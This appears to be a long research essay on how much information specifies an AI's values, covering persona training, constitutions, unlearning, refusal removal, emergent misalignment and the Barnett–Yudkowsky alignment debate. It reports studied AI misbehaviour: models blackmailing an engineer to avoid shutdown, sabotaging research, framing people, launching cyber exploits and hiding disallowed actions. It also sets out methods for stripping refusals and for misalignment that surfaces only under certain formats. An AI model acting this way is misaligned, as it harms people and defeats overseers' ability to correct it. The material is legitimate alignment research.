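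To test how firmly the models held their characters, the researchers gave them 500 prompts, each with an added instruction to drop any role-play and answer naturally. They used eight such instructions. A separate classifier then guessed which of the 11 personas each answer came from. Models with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary helpful assistant. Steering vectors worked much better than prompts for Llama and Gemma, but poorly for Qwen. The trained models stayed in character best on average, and those trained in both stages did better than those trained only by distillation.

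In another test, the original model gave the first answer in its usual voice, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model gave the next answer. After distillation alone, the classifier's score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. After both stages, the scores were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. A description can evidently have a more lasting effect when it is used in training than when it is given in a prompt.

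Maiya and colleagues also measured which traits the models preferred. They repeatedly offered a model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without naming its choice. GLM 4.5 Air then judged from the reply which trait the model had chosen. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The models also moved away from opposing traits, although the constitutions mostly describe the behaviour the researchers wanted. Ten sentences can therefore change a model's preferences among many traits at once. But GLM 4.5 Air was the teacher for all three models, so part of their agreement may come from how it interpreted the constitution. It was also the judge, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges could introduce bias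 and circularity.

Most of this evidence is about style. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, casual and poetic versions of Llama all declined, each in its own voice. The harmful persona did change the content of answers. With that persona, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67% to 54%, perhaps because the persona's constitution calls for plausible but misleading advice. None of the tests measured how a model acts when two of its values conflict.

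### Reasons as well as behaviour

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested conduct more directly by putting Claude models into fictional situations where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. In one, the model learns from company emails that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time, averaged over the three kinds of situation. The researchers then trained it further on different kinds of data.

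| Further training data | Size in tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI avoids the harmful option | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

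Examples of the right behaviour made little difference unless the AI also gave good reasons for it. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, yet training on this data matched the best result from direct training and used about 1/28 as many tokens.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits that covered a wider range of bad behaviour. Training directly on dilemmas similar to the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in the audits, where the advice data gave the best overall result. A developer who looked only at the test could easily have concluded that direct training had solved the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received direct training, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

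To produce the advice data, the researchers divided the constitution into sections and had Claude write scenarios and draft answers. Claude then rewrote each answer with the relevant section in view. Without this rewriting, the trained model made harmful choices 19% of the time, nearly as often as with no further training. Much of the data's effect therefore seems to have come from the constitution's text, although a second draft might have improved the answers even without it.

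At one bit per token, the three million tokens of advice would take up 375 kilobytes, more than 50 times the size of the compressed constitution. But a program could generate equivalent data from the constitution, the instructions for each step and a copy of Claude, so the size of a training set made this way is a poor measure of how much information the developers supplied.

In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained pretrained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. After some general chat training as well, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% after chat training alone, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. About 12,000 of the stories showed healthy psychological habits, such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, and described the characters' reasons and feelings. Adding these stories to the other documents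 cut misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. This fits the idea that a story specifies a character more fully than a list of traits does. However, they don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

*Model Spec Midtraining*, a related study summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, found that models generalised better from alignment training when they had first learned the content of their specification.

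A model can learn a description without fully adopting it. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and Claude Opus 4.5 still did. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in the test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Its training had apparently tied good behaviour more firmly to a character called Claude than to other characters the model might play.

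Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' results, their Anthropic colleague Lindsey (2026) gave a less hopeful assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take.

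The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that one common kind of training generalised poorly and that others did better on a limited set of tests. They warn that their methods can't replace well-designed rewards in reinforcement learning, and that a rate of zero on their tests doesn't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. Their comparisons are controlled but mostly involve Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Lindsey's judgement is more recent and draws on experience with more capable models. A few kilobytes of text, with suitable training, can therefore produce good scores on known tests, but it is much less certain that they are enough for reliable conduct in new situations.

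### How much of a person fits in a short profile?

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* starts from people's judgements and measures how much of the information in them survives in a written summary, whereas developers write a description first and then try to make a model match it. Its four main data sets cover political opinions in the United States, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgements, and each contains between 37,000 and 731,000 ratings.

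For each person, Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of the ratings and wrote a profile in plain English. A second model, Gemma 2 9B, then predicted the person's other ratings. The researchers had trained this second model on a different group of people. They compared its predictions when it knew nothing about the person with its predictions when it had *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*'s three kinds of description: demographic details, the written profile, or the earlier ratings themselves. The information in a profile is the reduction in the number of bits needed to encode a rating:

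information in profile = H(rating, given the question) − H(rating, given the question and the profile)

H is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual rating. If p is always 50% without the profile and 70% with it, H falls from 1 bit to about 0.51, so the profile supplies 0.49 bits per rating.

The earlier ratings contained the most information, and the profiles kept more than 70% of it in all four data sets. Demographic details usually added little, but they did better than profiles in the political survey, where a person's political affiliation predicted many of the answers. Combining a profile with demographics generally gave the best predictions.

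The 70% is a share of what the model could learn from someone's earlier ratings, which may be much less than everything there is to know about them. Suppose a rating has 1 bit of uncertainty when the model knows nothing about the person, and the earlier ratings reduce this to 0.5 bits. A profile that keeps 70% of the information in those ratings reduces it to 0.65 bits, so most of the uncertainty remains. The data set of moral judgements also treats each named value, right or duty as a separate "rater", so it doesn't measure differences between individual people.

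Some of the loss came from the model that wrote the profiles. Profiles written by smaller Gemma models were less useful than Gemini's, and for toxic language they were not significantly better than having no information about the rater. A better model might therefore keep more than 70%.

The researchers also checked that the plain meaning of the profiles explained the predictions. They gave Gemini two profiles and two sets of predicted answers, and asked it to match each profile to its answers. In one example, about whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, one profile put the collective good first and the other put individual liberty first. Gemini matched 80% to 96% of the pairs correctly, depending on the data set, where guessing would give 50%.

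People can also share profiles. The researchers sampled 100 profiles, picked a few that worked well for many people, and assigned each person the best match. With two profiles, the assignment takes one bit per person, and the profiles kept 60% of the information for toxic language and 51% for political opinions. With eight profiles, the assignment takes three bits, and the predictions were about as good as with an individual profile for each person. The profiles themselves must also be stored, but eight profiles of 200 words each would take only about 530 bytes at two bits per token.

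Shared profiles worked less well for hate speech and moral judgements, but still kept at least 20% of the information. The researchers may have missed better groupings, or these judgements may vary in too many ways to fit a few types. The second explanation is plausible for the moral data, which cover more than 4,000 values, rights and duties.

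## What does unlearning show about where values are stored?

If a model's values were stored in one small part of its weights, removing that part would remove the values and leave everything else intact. Researchers can test this with unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge or a behaviour from a model. So far, unlearning has mostly hidden knowledge and behaviours without deleting them, and removing one kind of refusal has often weakened others.

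### Training a model to forget

Unlearning usually needs two sets of examples. The forget set contains what the model should lose, such as text about building weapons, and the retain set contains what it should keep. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe a common method that trains the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

error on the retain set − error on the forget set

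The error is high when the model gives the text a low probability, so training makes the model less likely to produce the forget set while holding its other behaviour steady. Other methods train the model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens when it reads the forget set, or push its activations in a random direction. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never been trained on the material.

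A model that stops producing something may have lost the information (erasure) or may still contain it without using it (suppression). The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a middle level, where the information is weakened but partly recoverable. It classifies most methods that adjust weights through training as suppression and calls true forgetting an open problem.

When a toy network seems to have lost a feature, restoring a single number can bring most of it back. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. They made two features, A and B, use opposite directions along the same line. Removing B's direction more than doubled the error on A. Training only the output for B to stay close to zero left A unharmed, and the network seemed to lose B. Its score for telling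 inputs with B from inputs without it fell from 0.85 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Restoring the one number that sets the threshold for that output raised the score to 0.82.

Restoring the threshold worked because the part of the network that encodes the inputs was frozen during training. When training could change that part too, restoring the threshold no longer helped. So when an output is silent, the underlying signal may be intact, badly damaged, or somewhere in between.

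### The relearning test

Researchers tell suppression from erasure by briefly training the unlearned model and measuring how quickly the missing material returns. If training on a few examples restores much more than those examples contain, the rest must still have been in the weights.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tried this on a six-billion-parameter model after unlearning a set of scientific abstracts and computer code. One unlearning method had cut the model's accuracy on this material from 79% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. A single pass of training on the same material raised it to about 77%. Across their experiments, it was very hard to remove material permanently without wider damage, although this seemed to happen in one case.

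A model retrained on all the facts it was made to unlearn might just be learning them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ruled this out by training models on some of the removed facts and testing them on others that couldn't be guessed from the first group. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. The training examples didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so those answers must have come from the weights.

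Even unrelated training can bring removed material back. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that during such training a network's weights moved back along the path they took during unlearning, which random drift would not explain. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) describes unlearning as adding inhibitors that suppress a behaviour, and relearning as switching them off. Its method unlearns material in stages, each with its own inhibitor, so relearning one part need not bring back another.

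In the clearest experiment, Lee and colleagues trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a third network, starting from random weights, to copy the same predictions.

A formerly bilingual model, a network that had started from random weights, and a model that had never seen Korean all behaved alike. When each was trained on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model relearned the language quickly, while the other two were about equally slow to learn it. The same thing happened with multiplication and division. Two models can therefore behave alike and still differ greatly in what their weights contain.

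In the terms of the first section, the compressed size of the examples that restore a lost behaviour is an upper bound on the number of bits needed to specify that behaviour given the unlearned model. That number is small if unlearning only suppressed the behaviour, but if unlearning erased it, the number should be close to that for a model that never had the behaviour.

### Removing refusals in one subject

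Refusing requests is closer to having a value than knowing Korean is. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) removed refusals from two models with about seven billion parameters, one subject at a time. The subject was either cybersecurity or a broader category called safety. They then measured how often the models still refused requests in seven subjects. The table gives the percentage of requests refused in four of them.

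| Model | Safety | Cybersecurity | Bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 94 | 67 | 97 | 100 |
| Mistral, cybersecurity refusals removed | 64 | 6 | 95 | 99 |
| Mistral, safety refusals removed | 37 | 10 | 40 | 97 |
| Qwen, original | 98 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen, cybersecurity refusals removed | 91 | 10 | 95 | 100 |
| Qwen, safety refusals removed | 18 | 13 | 62 | 71 |

Removing cybersecurity refusals did limited damage elsewhere, mainly to Mistral's safety refusals. Removing safety refusals did much more damage, cutting Mistral's refusals on bias by 57 percentage points, although its refusals on toxicity barely changed. Both models' scores on a broad knowledge test fell by about one point or less, so the damage wasn't a general loss of ability.

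Mushtaq and colleagues then repeated the removal of safety refusals while also training the models on refusals from the other subjects. Mistral's cybersecurity refusals returned to their original level, but its refusals on bias reached only 57%. Qwen's refusals recovered to 55% on cybersecurity and 70% on bias. Safety refusals stayed low in both models.

The researchers also compared the subjects inside the original Mistral model, using activations from an early layer. The direction for safety overlapped with examples from all the other subjects, while the direction for cybersecurity overlapped mainly with safety. This matches the pattern of damage, but two removals are only weak evidence that overlap predicts how far damage spreads.

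Some of the spread is unsurprising, because a request for help with a cyberattack is also a safety matter. The study measured refusals, so it doesn't show that the models took on a malicious character. Qwen's refusals of harmless requests fell from 52% to 11% when it lost its safety refusals. That suggests the training weakened a general tendency to refuse across several subjects, and may have left the model's understanding of bias or toxicity unchanged.

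### Cutting out individual weights

Setting individual weights to zero is a more direct way to look for where values are stored. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, estimated how much each weight contributes to a model's harmful answers. They then set the weights that contributed most to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

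Cutting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights greatly reduced harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks. In a model with eight billion weights, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights, and a list of them would take roughly 95 to 180 kilobytes. Weights chosen from examples about malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm when cut, so different kinds of harmful answer depend partly on the same weights.

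This is the best evidence that something related to values is stored in a small part of a model, but the cut removed something narrow. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, though some of these had the right form but little usable content. The cut also made the models refuse some harmless requests, including questions about personal finance. The researchers couldn't use the same method to separate factual knowledge from the models' other abilities.

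The set of weights also seems to be compact partly because of post-training. Harmful answers were harder to separate from useful abilities in pretrained models. In successive versions of Olmo 3 7B, the separation grew during post-training, especially once preference training began. The compactness may therefore reflect how developers taught the model to refuse, and may be only weak evidence of how pretraining stored the idea of harm.

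Orgad and colleagues found another small set of weights that contributes to emergent misalignment. Removing these weights before training on bad medical, financial or sports advice reduced the broad misalignment, but the models still learned to give the bad advice. Removing the weights behind harmful answers didn't have this effect. Complying with a harmful request and volunteering a harmful opinion therefore seem to depend on different weights, even though they look like related failures.

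### Bringing good behaviour back

Corrective training is meant to restore a misaligned model's original character. Wang reports that a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time after further training on about 120 examples of secure code. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, reducing the rate to 0.5%, although the advice was unrelated to code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour remained above their original levels after longer training.

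*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tested which data restores good behaviour. Its 12 training sets each paired one of three subjects (medicine, finance or sports) with one of four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising or summarising). Misalignment spread more readily to new subjects than to new tasks. For example, a model trained to tutor badly in medicine was likely to tutor badly in finance too, but less likely to write bad summaries.

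Recovery depended much less on the match. Good examples from almost any of the 12 sets brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. Training a misaligned model to imitate a well-behaved one also worked, even on data chosen without regard to safety. Askin and colleagues suggest that good behaviour returns more easily than bad behaviour spreads because the models had already had extensive safety training. If so, the narrow harmful training left most of the original character in the weights.

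Other measurements show a less complete recovery. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained the models on the same number of correct examples of the same kind. At each stage, the models rated themselves on scales such as honest to dishonest, and a separate model scored the harmfulness of their answers to provocative prompts. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is worse.

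| Average score | Before | Misaligned | Realigned | Share of the rise reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated misalignment | 0.043 | 0.525 | 0.187 | 70% |
| Harmfulness, trivia models | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Harmfulness, code models | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 47% |

On average, the models' self-ratings moved most of the way back, but their behaviour moved less than halfway. Individual models varied widely. The largest trivia model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18, while the smallest code model's didn't fall at all. Vaugrante and colleagues scored only the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt, which may be why they found more remaining harm than Wang did. Under that method, a single bad answer can determine the score for a prompt, even if it would hardly change an average rate.

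The hidden misalignment that *Conditional misalignment* found can be rare or common, depending on the remedy. In one experiment, the researchers took GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and trained them further on 10,000 examples of good conversation. Misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. When the prompt asked for the answer formatted as code, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

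Mixing good and bad examples in one training set hid far more misalignment. Models trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when the prompt asked for code formatting.

### A small switch and what it controls

Damage that spreads from one subject to another suggests that the subjects share something in the weights. They could share the values themselves, or a mechanism for acting on values that are stored separately. The refusal experiments fit a shared mechanism at least as well as shared values, because models that changed what they would answer could still recognise harm.

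Quick recovery is good evidence that much of the content survives and that training mostly changes a small switch over it. But the size of the switch doesn't indicate the size of the content, just as a library's 20-bit catalogue number can point to either a pamphlet or an encyclopedia. The 95 kilobytes are the length of a list of cuts, and the knowledge of harm that survived those cuts could be far larger.

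How hard information is to erase also doesn't measure how much of it there is. A single telephone number could be hard to erase if thousands of weights each carried a trace of it.

Lee and colleagues came closer to measuring what remains after unlearning, because they could compare a model whose Korean had been suppressed with one trained on text that left Korean out. A similar comparison for human values would need a model that had learned language without learning what people care about. Such a model would be hard to build, because almost everything people write contains some evidence of what they care about.

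## Does a short selector refute the claim that values are complex?

A small file can change a model's values even if those values would take gigabytes to describe, because the file relies on what the model has already learned. The short selectors in the previous sections (steering vectors, adapters, written constitutions) therefore don't refute the claim that human values are complex. They do affect a separate dispute about whether that complexity makes it hard to build an AI that cares about the right things.

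### The case for simple values

The argument that values are simple starts from two small files. A 38-kilobyte adapter can make a model broadly malicious, and a constitution that compresses to about 7 kilobytes can guide the training of a well-behaved one. If values took hundreds of megabytes to describe, the argument goes, files this small couldn't change them.

A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* gives a more careful version of the argument, based on emergent misalignment. Models seem to represent evil as a general concept that covers insecure code, false medical advice and support for Hitler, and one or a few directions in the activations often control it. The commenter infers that very few dimensions underlie a model's understanding of morality, and presumably the structure of morality in its training text.

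The refutation relies on the weak assumption that changing something takes as much information as describing it. Switching a phone from English to Finnish changes about one byte of its settings, but describing Finnish takes far more than a byte.

### What the inequality allows

The relationship between the two lengths follows from the first section:

K(values) ≤ K(model) + K(values given model) + a constant

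Suppose the model is the larger Olmo 3, whose weights take up 64 gigabytes, and a 10-kilobyte selector gives it the right values. Specifying human values then takes at most 64 gigabytes plus 10 kilobytes, plus a small constant. Shrinking the selector to 10 bytes would lower this limit by less than one part in six million, because K(model) is so much larger than the selector.

The inequality doesn't show that values are complex either, since it only gives an upper limit on how much information they take to describe. A 10-kilobyte selector is compatible with values that take one kilobyte to describe from scratch and with values that take 50 gigabytes.

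A short selector would be good evidence that values are simple only if the model contained no information about them. In that case, specifying the values would take about as much information with the model as without it. But pretraining includes an enormous amount of text about what people want, so this condition clearly fails.

### Describing an elephant to an alien

Another commenter on the bottleneck essay makes the same point with an elephant. A language model probably has one direction, or very few, for "elephant", but sending an alien a single 16-bit number wouldn't explain elephants to it. The number gives a position along a direction, and the direction means something only inside the network. The alien would need the network to turn the number into text about trunks and herds, and would learn nothing from the number alone. The commenter adds that the number of directions doesn't determine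 how many examples a mind needs to learn about goodness or elephants.

The first commenter admitted to having been "a bit glib" and suggested that the missing content might be in the weights that respond to the goodness direction and connect it to everything else the model knows. On this account, the direction is a scale on which the model rates things as better or worse, and those weights contain its conception of goodness. The length of that conception would depend on how much of the network is involved, which nobody has measured. But it can't exceed the size of the whole model, 8 gigabytes for the eight-billion-weight models mentioned earlier.

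This limit is about ten times the size of the human genome and falls near the middle, on a logarithmic scale, of Dearnaley's range of 100 megabytes to a terabyte. If the model's concept of goodness is accurate enough, the limit rules out the upper half of that range but doesn't affect the lower half.

The first commenter also guessed that fewer than ten dimensions would account for most of the variation in how people rank actions, with a general sense of goodness as the most important. The reply was that each dimension could still have a long description, though not an arbitrarily long one. If ten dimensions shared 8 gigabytes equally, each could take 800 megabytes to define.

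### Barnett's challenge

The complexity of values may no longer be much of an obstacle if a model can learn them from text. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) makes this case against Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger.

Barnett accepts that MIRI never expected a very advanced AI to have trouble understanding people. But an AI that understands human values might lie about them or say nothing. Developers would also need a value function they could consult to find out reliably how good any outcome is. Barnett argues that MIRI treated building this function as a hard problem, separate from making an AI care about the function's output. As evidence, he cites a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".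 In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The first difficulty Soares named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.

GPT-4 could already answer ethical questions sensibly and usually did what people meant, even when their words were imprecise. Barnett concludes that developers could soon ask such a model whether an outcome is good and use its answers as the missing function. This function would be about as accurate as an ordinary person's judgement, which he thinks is enough because the essay about the Outcome Pump concerned the judgements that its owner, an ordinary person, would make. In his view, the complexity of values shows that an AI has to learn them rather than have programmers write them out, but it gives little evidence about whether alignment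 is hard.

Alignment theorists had considered this kind of shortcut in an Arbital article that Barnett quotes. The article says that a rule for working out human values from evidence might be much shorter than the values themselves, but that as of 2017 nobody had proposed a formal rule that survived criticism. A short program that asks a language model questions is at least a candidate for such a rule.

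### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He considers the difference between what an AI can predict and what it prefers important. In his view, the complexity of values matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, which is harder and more dangerous than getting a single bit in. He thinks having the same information in the AI's predictive model isn't enough.

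A third participant restated the disagreement in terms of bits. In this summary, Yudkowsky's position was that complex values are a small target that an AI won't come to care about by chance, and Barnett's was that a very short message, a piece of code that prompts GPT to say what is good, now points to roughly human values. Barnett agreed that the summary was reasonably accurate.

One critic answered that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up what is good. That program would take very few bits too, but nobody thinks it would solve part of the alignment problem. Others found the comparison unfair because a person on the phone is slow and doesn't know the details of the decision, while a language model inside the AI could share the AI's knowledge and follow its reasoning as it happened.

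The exchange shows why a short pointer isn't enough. The code can obtain an answer, but something else has to make the AI act on it, even when another action would serve some other goal better.

### Why caring might be harder than knowing

A defender of MIRI's position argues that "reality 'bites back'" against an AI's false beliefs but not against its wrong preferences. A reasoning flaw that prevents an AI from understanding human psychology will probably also hurt its performance in economics or biochemistry, so training for general ability tends to remove the flaw. But an AI that doesn't care about people may be just as good at astrophysics as one that does.

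The same defender gives the example of an AI whose developers want it to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose it wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible, but believes that making diamonds is the best way to do this, perhaps because it has worked out what its developers want. It behaves like the intended AI, so training puts no pressure on its goal to change.

The commenter 1a3orn replied that the training objective can "bite back" against any behaviour the developers choose. If half the examples reward doing the right thing, training will penalise bad behaviour as much as false beliefs. The feedback also becomes more detailed as the model improves. For example, a model that has learned never to lie can then learn that lying to Nazis to protect someone is acceptable.

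This reply is convincing for behaviour that developers can observe and judge correctly. It doesn't help with the diamond example, where the two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training and would lead to different behaviour only later.

Another participant framed the problem in terms of conditional description length, comparing the complexity of the intended goal, given the AI's model of the world, with that of every other goal that would also do well in training. Suppose that, given the model, "do what is good for people" takes 100 bits to specify and "do what the people rating me will approve of" takes 80. Both selectors are extremely short, but a learner that halves a goal's initial probability for each extra bit would favour the second, unintended goal by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

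Twenty bits of evidence from training examples could cancel this advantage, but only if the examples distinguish between the two goals. The goals differ when people approve of something that is bad for them. If those same people provide the ratings, training will reward what they approve of, and the evidence will favor the wrong goal.

### What each side gets right

Yudkowsky is right that a model's knowledge of human values doesn't show that those values can be described briefly from scratch. It also doesn't show that an AI will act on them. But his argument that complexity makes the remaining task harder is weaker if a model can supply most of the information. Once a model has learned both a complicated concept and a simple one, pointing to the complicated one need not take many more bits.

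One commenter concluded that if understanding preferences is easy, the difficulty can't come from their complexity. MIRI's side replied that complexity alone isn't the issue, because preferences also lack the automatic correction that beliefs get. On that view, even a goal with a one-bit description could be hard to install reliably. The number of bits in a selector measures how much information developers have to supply, but not how likely a particular training method is to put that information in the right place.

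Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good with language this early, and that this changed some of their predictions. A year after the original post, Barnett said that he had been careless with his wording but hadn't changed his mind. He restated his main point as a claim about behaviour. Around 2015, many people who wrote about AI safety expected an AI to pursue a flawed goal rigidly and literally, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended.

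A later reviewer of the post identified a change that both sides could accept. In 2007, people on LessWrong thought that only a superintelligence could put approximate human values into a convenient form, and that it would kill everyone before this could help. By 2023, language models could safely do the same task. In a May 2024 note, however, Yudkowsky maintains that his original essay was about the complexity of what an AI has to want.

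VojtaKovarik broadly agrees with Yudkowsky but is closer to Barnett on current systems. He thinks language models already care about people's preferences, and the problem is getting powerful AIs to care robustly. They would have to avoid also caring about other things, apply their values correctly in new situations, and retain those values under much stronger pressure to optimise. This standard is more useful than asking whether a model cares at all, because researchers can test parts of it.

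The dispute continues over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* criticises one of the book's central arguments, that AIs produced by current machine learning will have motives too alien to be safe. If an AI can be safe without sharing most human values, its developers may need to specify much less than the full set of those values.

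### Do examples select a value or a surface feature?

Training examples can fit several values equally well, and a model may learn one the developers didn't intend. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models favor a moral value or a superficial preference as the explanation for a user's choices when both fit.

In one of their examples, a user chooses between AI tools for analysing legal contracts. One tool tries to avoid harming people and adapts to the user. The other corrects its past errors and always behaves the same way. The user consistently picks tools of the first kind, which could mean that they care about avoiding harm or that they like adaptive software. The researchers then swap the features, so that one tool avoids harm but never adapts, and the other adapts but puts correcting errors first. The model has to predict which the user will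 choose.

The benchmark uses 11 values, including justice, keeping promises and tradition, and 20 pairs of superficial preferences, such as formal or informal forms of address. The choices come from eight areas of life, including healthcare, finance and education. Each prompt contains 5, 20 or 40 earlier choices followed by one test question. The main score is the proportion of predictions that follow the value:

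deep value generalisation rate = predictions that follow the value / all predictions

Across nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, the rate was 0.30, where random guessing would give 0.50. Individual models ranged from 0.23 to 0.40. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. The rate also varied with the value, reaching 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism.

More examples didn't help. The rate was 0.31 with the fewest and 0.30 with 20 or 40. The Bayesian calculation for characters would predict this. Each choice is equally likely under both explanations, so its likelihood ratio is one and it provides zero bits of evidence between them. Forty such choices also provide zero bits, so the model's answer depends on its prior.

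A single example that separated the two explanations could be more informative than all 40. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to the user caring about avoiding harm, and then sees the user choose a tool that avoids harm but never adapts. If that choice is four times as likely when the user cares about avoiding harm as when they don't, an ideal reasoner would raise the probability to 63%. The benchmark deliberately leaves out such examples, and Ashkinaze and colleagues describe it as a worst case.

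A prediction based on the superficial feature isn't necessarily a mistake, because the earlier choices don't show which explanation is true. But even when the researchers explicitly told the models to follow the deeper value, the rate rose only to 0.33. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning often focused on the superficial features. The models did much better when the prompt named the value behind each choice, so their main difficulty seems to be working out which value the examples have in common.

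People could recognise the values in these scenarios. Participants who were told which value a user preferred predicted the matching choice 91% of the time. Because they were told the value, this isn't a fair comparison with the models' 0.30.

The results are also only indirect evidence about alignment training. The models were predicting a user's choices from examples in a prompt, not acquiring values of their own, and the newest of them date from early 2025. Later models might do better, but even a perfect learner would face the problem with the examples. If every honest answer in a training set is also polite, a learner can't tell from the set whether the developers want honesty or politeness.

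Kutasov and colleagues found that training worked much better when the AI explained the values behind its choices than when it only behaved well, which suggests one remedy. Stated reasons can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour, although a model could also learn to give good reasons without being guided by them.

### A human repertoire

Selection works best for values that people have already written about. The LessWrong commenter beren argues that fine-tuning doesn't have to specify human values from scratch, because the pretrained model already represents them well as concepts and developers only have to prioritize them over the alternatives. He adds that this wouldn't be true of an arbitrary morality that appears nowhere in human text, but that nobody wants to build one.

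A counting argument shows how few value systems a short selector can reach. Suppose a value system consists of answers to a million yes-or-no moral questions, which allows 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible systems. A 10-kilobyte steering vector contains 81,920 bits, so vectors of that size can select at most 2 to the power of 81,920 systems, or one in every 2 to the power of 918,080. Most of the unreachable systems are random lists of verdicts that nobody would want. Steering works only if pretraining has made the systems people do want reachable.

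Some of the values that would make an AI safe may not be typical human values. One participant in the debate over Barnett's post listed corrigibility (a willingness to let people correct or shut down the AI), having a low impact on the world, and not optimising too hard. The participant argued that people don't have these values, so the training data doesn't contain them. Another replied that people write about all of them, and that corrigibility is largely a more detailed version of continuing to do what certain people say.

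The second participant is probably right that a model can learn the concepts from such discussions. But helpful people appear in millions of texts, while agents that are far more capable than people and willingly accept human correction appear mostly in theory and fiction. A selector for such an agent may therefore have to be longer, or leave more of the agent's behaviour unspecified.

A similar problem arises if people want an AI to follow the values they would have if they were wiser. The commenter hairyfigment points out that a language model asked what a smarter version of humanity would want would have to apply the word "smarter" to cases that have mostly never existed. People use the word inconsistently, so the training text doesn't determine the right answer. A more capable model might only become better at predicting what such people would say, without caring about what they valued.

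Resolution's essay raises the issue for superintelligent systems as a whole. Africa and Irving expect such systems to outgrow the structure that pretraining supplies, and they hope to choose a good starting point and keep the system on a predictable path as it improves. Once the system exceeds human level, the training signal would have to come from methods in which models help people supervise other models. The original selector might then be only the first of many pieces of information that determine the system's final values.

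### Behaviour that nobody measured

A selector can also be short because the test of success leaves something out. Fixing a character's position along 19 directions in Llama 3.3 70B leaves 8,173 dimensions free at that layer. Africa and Irving warn that if researchers find a thousand important dimensions and choose the right point among them, training may push bad behaviour into a thousand others.

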